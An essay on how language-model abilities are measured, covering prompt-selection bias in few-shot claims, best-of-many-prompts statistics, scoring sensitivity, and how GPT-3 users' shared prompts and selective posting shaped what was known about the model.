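A researcher with several hundred labelled examples can try many prompts on them and keep the best. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, object that the result is no longer few-shot. The prompt may show the model only five examples, but the researcher used hundreds more to choose it and could have trained a model on those. Perez and colleagues apply the objection to OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, since Brown and colleagues had compared phrasings and numbers of examples on development sets.

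Perez and colleagues tested how well they could choose a prompt using only five labelled examples. They used nine models and 41 types of factual question, such as where a person was born, with about 12 prompts for each type. One method, cross-validation, hides each example in turn and measures how much probability the model gives the hidden answer when the prompt contains the other four. The second method has the model predict each example from those before it. They averaged over all 120 orders of the five examples so that the choice wouldn't depend on a lucky order.

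Both methods picked prompts that scored 5 to 7 points below the best one, closing only 20 to 40 percent of the gap between an average prompt and the best. With the full GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for a random choice. Across all models, about a quarter of its choices were roughly 13 percent worse than the average prompt. On the models small enough to test cheaply, raising the number of labelled examples to 40 brought no clear improvement.

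The examples used to search for a prompt are a serious objection to the claim that GPT-3 could pick up a task from only a handful of examples. They are a weaker objection to the claim that GPT-3 could do the task at all. Choosing a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so if the chosen prompt works on new questions, the model can do the task, however many examples were used to find the prompt.

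### The best of fifty guesses

Trying many prompts can also produce a high score when the model has no ability at the task. Suppose a model guesses on 100 yes-or-no questions. Its expected score is 50 percent, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. If someone tries 50 prompts and the guesses are independent, the best score will average about 61 percent, or 2.25 standard errors above the expected score. The table gives the expected best score, in percent, for other numbers of prompts and questions.

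| Prompts tried | 20 questions | 100 questions | 638 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 63 | 56 | 52 |
| 10 | 67 | 58 | 53 |
| 50 | 75 | 61 | 54 |

Testing the winning prompt on 100 new questions removes its false advantage. It won because its guesses happened to fit the old questions, so its expected score on the new ones is 50 percent again. A prompt that really works would keep most of its lead. The new questions work as a check only once, because revising the prompt after seeing the result and retesting it on them is another search for a prompt that fits those particular questions.

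Perez and colleagues turned this into rules for publication. Researchers should list every prompt they considered and explain how they chose among them. They should count every labelled example that influenced any decision, go straight to the test set once the prompt is final, and report how many times they ran the test, which should ideally be once. Few early users kept the records these rules require. Reynolds and McDonell, for example, don't report how many layouts they tried before the two in their translation experiment.

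The same arithmetic shows which of the users' claims are stronger and which are weaker. The best result on the 638 items of Word in Context is far higher than picking the best of a set of guesses could produce.

The weakest evidence comes from cases where someone reworded a single question until GPT-3 answered it correctly. If GPT-3 guessed at random and independently each time, five wordings of a yes-or-no question would produce at least one correct answer 97 percent of the time.

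This luck may slightly affect Perez and colleagues' own comparison. They appear to have picked the best prompt for each type of question using the same 120 questions they scored it on. If so, part of its lead over prompts chosen without those questions would disappear on new questions.

### Counting tasks that the model never attempted

A low score can also come from a prompt that fails to set the task, which is why Reynolds and McDonell wanted a second score without the items that the model never attempted. For a test marked right or wrong, the two scores are related by

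overall accuracy = share attempted × accuracy on attempted items.

Two models could each get 60 of 100 questions right even if the first attempted all 100 and the second attempted only 70, leaving blanks or writing more questions instead of answering the other 30. The second model would then be right on 86 percent of its attempts. A clearer prompt might raise its score a great deal but hardly change the first model's.

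The second score can overstate a model's ability, though. If the model tends to leave the hardest questions blank, the remaining ones are easier than the test as a whole. Somebody also has to decide what counts as an attempt, which is simple for a row of underscores and harder for a vague or irrelevant sentence. Publishing both scores lets readers see how much that decision matters.

### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

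Tests that compare the probabilities of fixed answers never leave a blank, but the answer they record may not be the model's choice. If a model is about to write "The answer is B", the probabilities that its next token is A, B, C or D are poor evidence of which answer it would give.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, measured how much the prompt affects the scores of models trained to follow instructions. They ran seven models on six tests, with 12 prompt templates for each test. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, they first scored the open models by the probabilities of the options. The accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the models wrote out their answers and another language model checked them against the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

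The ranking of models also became more stable, with the average correlation between rankings under different templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models. On a mathematics test, a conventional program that recognised equivalent formulas did as well as the judge. The improvement therefore came from accepting correct answers in any form, which doesn't always require a language model.

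Individual answers can change with the template even when the total score is stable. Human annotators checked answers to a sample of questions under all 12 templates. For 27 percent of the questions, some templates led to a right answer and others to a wrong one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48 percent. The gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average, but they matter to a person who asks only one question.

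Language models used as judges are also sensitive to their prompts. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges' scores shifted when researchers changed the order of the grading criteria or the labels for the grades. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang introduced a benchmark for this problem in *JudgeSense* (2026). The problem is probably less serious in Hua and colleagues' tests, where the judge had the correct answer and only had to check whether the response matched it. Replacing the judge with one from another company barely changed their results.

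### Best, average and worst prompts

Once researchers test many prompts, they have to decide which result to report. The best prompt's score, measured on new questions, shows what a skilled and persistent user could get from the model. This score is the relevant one for deciding whether the model has an ability, which is what users in 2020 were mostly trying to find out. The average score over reasonable prompts estimates what someone would get from a single untested prompt. The worst prompt's score matters to a company whose customers will word their requests in ways it can't control.

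A model's worst, average and best accuracies across prompts can change by different amounts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports all three for Llama3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. They were 47, 58 and 65 percent with a method that used a single template, and 65, 70 and 72 percent with one that mixed all the templates. The worst accuracy rose by 18 points and the best by only 7, so reporting only the best score would have missed most of the benefit.

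*One prompt is not enough* (2026) compared published scores for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for searching and sorting, with the range of scores from many prompts. Several published scores were far below what a typical prompt would give, while others were unusually high. An unlucky default prompt can therefore make a good model look worse than a weaker one.

In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), six models rated 2,780 items with 58 prompts. For most of the models, averaging the 58 ratings of each item gave better agreement with the reference ratings than any single prompt did. The choice of model usually mattered more than the choice of prompt. *Trick or Neat* (2025) likewise found that most models' performance at recognising ambiguous sentences varied little across eight templates, and no template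 was best for every model.

Some researchers use models to predict how people would answer surveys. For this purpose, a model should be as sensitive to changes in a question as people are, rather than perfectly consistent. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) found that people gave the same answer to paraphrased questions about 85 percent of the time, while eight of the nine models did so every time. Reversing the answer options on a question about interest in politics changed how often people chose one option by 4.4 percentage points, compared with 10.6 points for the Mistral model and half a point or less for the others.

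### Right once and right every time

A model's answers can also vary when the prompt stays the same. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that Google published in November, measured consistency on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

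The five best of 18 models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. With four tries, all five succeeded at least once in every family. When a model had to succeed every time across repeated runs and variations, the five averaged 85.8 percent, and the weakest of the 18 fell to 18.6 percent.

The pattern of the errors explains much of the difference. A model that always failed the same three families in a hundred would score 97 percent on all three measures. If it instead failed at random, with a 3 percent chance on each try, it would almost never fail four times in a row, but it would succeed on all four tries only 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴). The best models' results look much more like the second case, so these models evidently have the abilities being tested but sometimes fail to use them.

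Kelly and colleagues chose their original questions partly because at least one of five earlier models had failed them in four tries. The results therefore overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, as Marcus and Davis's screening did with GPT-3. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text.

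## What many users find that a test suite does not

The number of people writing prompts matters when a score depends this much on the prompt. The GPT-3 paper's test suite was a fixed set of scored tasks, and OpenAI printed a single prompt format for most of them. By March 2021, tens of thousands of developers were using the API, and AI Dungeon's players were writing prompts too. These users published many of the prompts that worked, so a newcomer could start from one and change it. But nobody organised the search for prompts or kept a full record of it.

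### Where users posted what they found

Many discoveries first appeared on Twitter, on personal blogs and on forums such as LessWrong and Hacker News. Some of the discussion was private. Branwen, replying to the LessWrong question *I'm looking for examples of GPT-3 prompts to achieve certain effects*, recommended the API users' group on Slack, a workplace chat service, because its members used the API, unlike people who typed things into AI Dungeon and wondered why they got different results. Search engines don't cover Slack groups, so a prompt shared only there was hard for anyone else to find.

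Other users made collections. *gpt3-list* gathered links to things that people were "claiming" GPT-3 could do and described them as unverified. *gpt-scrolls* (Araoz, 2020) stored the prompts themselves, so that a programmer could run one with a line or two of code. Araoz invited contributions of prompts that were effective, short and unlikely to produce harmful text. A contributor could also propose deleting an example if the prompt worked equally well without it. The collection gives no success rates, so contributors had to judge what "equally well" meant.

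Copying also obscured who had written what. Two of Araoz's parody prompts contain the sentences about a cold day on Privet Drive that Literary Hub credited to GPT-3. One prompt ends with those sentences and leaves the model to continue, which makes it more likely that Branwen wrote them himself, but neither file names him.

### One find, from 4chan to published papers

The easiest discovery to trace is that GPT-3 could often solve a sum if a character worked through it aloud. Branwen's index of links on the subject, the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, lists several anonymous 4chan posts from 2020. In one, players talk to Holo, the wolf-girl. Another is a screenshot in which someone had Lilly, a character from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*, work through arithmetic aloud. On 17 July, the Twitter user KaryoKleptid posted two examples from AI Dungeon. In the second, GPT-3 tried possible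 answers one after another and checked each, like a loop in a computer program. Robertson later posted an experiment with recursion on LessWrong.

Other users applied the idea outside arithmetic. On Hacker News, a user called blixt recommended having GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses. Araoz's collection includes a prompt that does this with eight solved examples, in which a thought in parentheses comes before each reply. In one example, the question is why Bill Gates became the first president of the United States, the thought is that George Washington was the first president, and the reply is that Gates wasn't president. Brockman's method for Word in Context, which the directory dates to 2020, also had GPT-3 write something down before it answered. The similarity doesn't prove that any of these users got the idea from the players.

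Shared prompts could also spread mistakes. The last of the eight examples is an old riddle about something brown that has a head and a tail but no legs. The correct answer is a penny, but in the prompt the thought is to "just pick something with four legs" and the reply is a dog, so everyone who ran the prompt gave GPT-3 a wrong answer to imitate.

KaryoKleptid and Robertson had guided GPT-3 from one step to the next, which Reynolds and McDonell considered a limitation for large tests. Their own metaprompts needed no human guidance. In the papers on scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting, academic groups later measured how such prompts affected accuracy. In 2022 Kojima and colleagues found that a single phrase, "Let's think step by step", improved reasoning on several kinds of problem without any solved examples.

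Model size may have helped the players find the method first. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, the method appeared to work only in models with more than 80 billion weights. Only one of the eight models in OpenAI's paper was that large, so a researcher who tried the idea on a smaller, cheaper one would probably have given it up.

Later accounts often leave the players out. Akyürek and Akyürek credit papers from 2021 and 2022. IEEE Spectrum credits a team at Google and dates the technique to 2023, a year after that team's paper. The missing record of failed attempts is a more practical loss, because nobody can say how often the dialogues worked. Robertson commented that finding the right prompts hadn't been trivial and that he had almost quit several times, but few others described their failures.

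### Many attempts and many copies

Suppose one attempt in 1,000 brings out an ability. A researcher might make roughly ten independent attempts before moving on to the next task. By the formula used for Branwen's poems, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 percent. With 5,000 attempts, the chance is 99 percent. A large group of users can therefore find a prompt that a small team would almost certainly miss, even if no user is more skilled than the researchers.

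The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and copied prompts are not. Suppose that one prompt in 100 can bring out the ability and that such a prompt succeeds on 10 percent of its runs. On average, one attempt in 1,000 still works. If users write k different prompts and run each of them m times, the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − [1 − 0.01 × (1 − 0.9ᵐ)]ᵏ.

The table applies this formula to 5,000 attempts in every row.

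| Different prompts | Runs of each | Chance of at least one success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 99 |
| 500 | 10 | 96 |
| 50 | 100 | 39 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 1 |

Running each prompt a few times costs little and guards against an unlucky sample. But if thousands of people start with the same default prompt, as Lacker did, most of them are repeating one attempt. A user who substantially changes a copied prompt is making a partly new attempt. For example, replacing Holo with Lilly tests whether the character matters, but the new prompt will probably fail wherever the old one did.

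Once a prompt works, copying it also lets other people check the result on their own questions. A large group needs this check more than a small one because it produces more prompts that work by luck.

### What users did differently

OpenAI could have matched the number of its users' attempts by running more prompts itself, but the variety of their interests would have been harder to match. Harley Turan, one of the people who generated React components, also found that GPT-3 could suggest plausible colour codes for emoji. Araoz's collection includes folk tunes in ABC notation, which represents melodies with letters, and a prompt for a recipe that uses two bananas, three tomatoes, a litre of milk and six eggs. The folk tune test requires someone who knows folk music, both to think of it and to judge whether the new tune is any good.

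Users could also change the task, whereas an item in a test suite fixes the question and usually the form of the answer. Reynolds and McDonell noted that GPT-3 barely beat guessing in some subjects of a large multiple-choice test, although its longer completions suggested wide knowledge. They suspected that this was partly due to the format, because the first token of the model's answer had to settle the choice. A user who only wants the right answer can drop that format. But the new task may be easier than the old one, especially if the user's hints contain part of the answer.

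In long exchanges, users could also find abilities that appear only after a correction, which a test that scores one completion per question would miss. When a reader got a useless reply to Robertson's question about adding up a list, Robertson said that the reader had probably given up too soon and could have responded with more information.

But improving prompts by hand also makes it harder to tell what the model did. Nostalgebraist raised this objection in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), a draft he wrote in July and published in November, warning that he no longer fully endorsed all of it. He argued that the result of a hand-improved prompt measures the person and the machine together, and that comparisons between models are unfair if people work harder on the larger one. He doubted that the smallest GPT-2 would have shown much if it had received as much attention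 as GPT-3, but nobody had tested this.

He also pointed out that larger models get better both at doing a task and at guessing which task the prompt writer has in mind. If GPT-3 succeeds with a vague prompt and GPT-2 fails, GPT-2 may still have the ability and just need a clearer prompt.

Some of these advantages could be built into a fixed test. Reynolds and McDonell suggested text games, in which a model has to keep track of objects, gather information and deal with other characters over many turns. Every model would play the same game, without help from a person.

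### What API users asked for

The prompts that people posted are a poor guide to their everyday use of the API. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, provides better evidence. It uses prompts collected from API users, which contractors sorted by purpose. The last column of the table below compares these categories with the scored tests in the original GPT-3 paper.

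| Purpose | Share of prompts (%) | Scored in the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text | 45.6 | Only whether news articles passed as human |
| Questions without a source text | 12.4 | Yes |
| Brainstorming | 11.2 | No |
| Chat | 8.4 | Single replies about a passage |
| Rewriting | 6.6 | Translation |
| Summarising | 4.2 | No |
| Classification | 3.5 | Yes |
| Other | 3.5 | – |
| Questions about a supplied text | 2.6 | Yes |
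| Extracting information | 1.9 | Partly, in reading tests |

Question answering and classification, which are easy to score automatically, make up about 18 percent of the prompts, while generation and brainstorming make up 57 percent. The GPT-3 paper therefore concentrated on a small part of what these users wanted.

The percentages describe prompts from the Playground, a web page where people try out models by hand, rather than all API traffic. Ouyang and colleagues excluded customers' finished applications, kept at most about 200 prompts per user, and removed prompts that shared a long opening with another one. These filters probably reduced the share of classification. If someone sorted 10,000 reviews using prompts that all began with the same solved examples, nearly all of those prompts would be removed, while another user's requests for 100 different stories would all be kept.

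The prompts also don't show what people asked of the base model in 2020. Users sent them to an early version of InstructGPT, which became available in early 2021. People may ask different things of a model that follows instructions, and according to the paper, they hadn't often given the ordinary GPT-3 instructions of this kind.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether public datasets could replace users' requests as training data. They trained one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0, both large collections of public language tasks. They then compared both models with InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they hadn't used in training. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's output 78 percent of the time over the FLAN version's and 79 percent over the T0 version's. InstructGPT had an advantage because its training prompts came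 from the same source as the test prompts. Even so, a million examples of standard tasks evidently hadn't prepared GPT-3 well for what people typed into the Playground.

### Successes without failures

Users mostly posted what worked. In *GPT-3*, Sabeti says that his comparison of story openings contained no cherry-picking, "unlike most of my other GPT-3 posts". He chose the best responses for an essay in which an AI doubts that humans are intelligent. He was unusually open about this, and readers of other posts often had to guess how selective the user had been. After someone shared a religious text by GPT-3 on the discussion site MetaFilter (*The holy founding text of The Church of the Next Word*, 2020), one reader wondered how many tries it had taken to get ten items numbered from one to ten.

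The effect can be large even if people post some failures. Suppose a prompt works 5 percent of the time, and users post half of their successes and one in a hundred of their failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, they would post 25 successes and nine or ten failures. A reader who counted the posts would conclude that the prompt works more than 70 percent of the time.

Some people drew sweeping conclusions from such samples. In July 2020, the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2020) published a post that linked to AI Dungeon conversations and to a prompt for readers to copy. The post suggested that GPT-3 appeared to have achieved preliminary versions of passing the Turing test and solving general problems. A few selected conversations can't support that conclusion, because people had little reason to share dull or incoherent ones.

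Attempts to repeat posted results were a useful correction, but their failures could be hard to interpret. A LessWrong reader used AI Dungeon to try to reproduce examples from a Reddit collection of GPT-3's most impressive feats and got nothing nearly as good. After the reader asked for a French translation, the game began translating later prompts at random. The posted examples may have been lucky, or the game's changes to the model and its context may have interfered.

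Critics could select for failures. Marcus and Davis left out the questions that AI Dungeon answered well, so their list overstates failure, much as the enthusiasts' posts overstate success. Combining the two collections wouldn't produce a fair sample, because nobody knows how much either side left out.

Users' reports also have gaps. People without an invitation to the API could pay ten dollars a month for AI Dungeon's GPT-3 version, but that was a different system. English made up more than 96 percent of Ouyang and colleagues' dataset. People share what is amusing or what they hope to sell. Branwen called the standard tests "deadly dull", and few users besides Brockman spent weeks on something like Word in Context. If nobody posted about a task, most likely nobody had tried it for long.

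### What a test suite provides

The results of a test suite include the questions that a model gets wrong. GPT-3 scored 25.5 percent on four-digit addition, so it failed nearly three times in four, which no collection of successful sums can show. Researchers choose the questions before they see the answers, and they can give the same questions to the next model. A suite may also contain tasks that nobody would try for fun.

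A common measure also lets people determine which of several prompts is best. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to compare InstructGPT fairly with ordinary GPT-3, so two of them, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, competed to write the best prefix, a text placed before a user's instruction to make GPT-3 more likely to follow it. Each spent an hour with GPT-3 and came up with his two best prefixes. A model trained to predict the contractors' preferences then scored GPT-3's output with each prefix on the same set of prompts, and Almeida won.

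Contractors preferred the full-size InstructGPT over plain GPT-3 85 percent of the time, but only 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 had a prefix with examples. Two people had written four prefixes in two hours, far fewer than the API's users would have produced. But because every prefix was tested the same way, the result shows how much the prompt helped and how much of InstructGPT's advantage remained.

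People's preferences can serve as a common measure for open-ended tasks, though a rougher one than checking the answer to an arithmetic problem. The contractors who helped train InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. They also had to guess what the person who wrote the prompt intended, so their preferences may differ from that person's.

Developers also have the advantage of access to the weights. Nostalgebraist compared ordinary prompting to testing a mouse in a maze without giving it a reason to reach the end, and recommended putting food there. For a language model, this means training a small added component, with the original weights frozen, to get the right answers out of the model. This training directly optimizes the component to draw on whatever the model has learned. API users couldn't do this in 2020.

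His argument applied to OpenAI's tests as much as to users' demonstrations. On most tasks, GPT-3 with examples in the prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model about 500 times smaller. Nostalgebraist concluded that either GPT-3 had learned far more than its scores showed or its extra size had helped very little, and that prompting could not settle which. He corrected himself in a later note, citing a March 2021 paper with a method that made GPT-type models competitive with BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE. He knew of no comparable result for a model as large as GPT-3.

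### Developers and outside users in 2025 and 2026

A developer can also search broadly with its own model. For example, a company could give its model 4,000 open mathematics problems, try one prompt on each, and get 400 solutions.

This search would have the main advantage of a test suite, which is that the number of problems tried is known, including the failures. It would also cover far more problems than any single user could try. But its prompts would vary little, so the model might be able to solve some of the 3,600 remaining problems with a different prompt. If a second prompt had only a 1 percent chance of solving each of them, it would solve about 36 more on average.

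Outside users could make that second attempt only if the company had released the model. In 2020, people with API access could test the model described in OpenAI's paper. When a developer keeps its strongest model private, only the developer and the people it allows to use the model can look for what its tests have missed.

Skilful prompting may also matter less for some mathematics problems now than it did for arithmetic with GPT-3. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions that a general-purpose OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one shot in May 2026.

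People outside AI companies still publish what they discover about the models they can use. Branwen's directory lists a 2025 post by Burnham on coaxing proofs for USA Mathematical Olympiad problems out of OpenAI's o3-mini-high. It also lists a post by Simon Willison about watching OpenAI's o3 guess a photo's location. Model developers publish similar demonstrations. In a 2026 post, for example, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had a team of Claude models build a C compiler and "(mostly) walked away".

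Mathematics suits amateurs with access to a released model especially well because a program such as Lean can check a proof. Once Lean accepts a proof of the right statement, the problem is solved, no matter how many failed attempts the user leaves out. A correct guess about a photo is much weaker evidence, since a few lucky guesses picked from thousands of attempts would look just as impressive.
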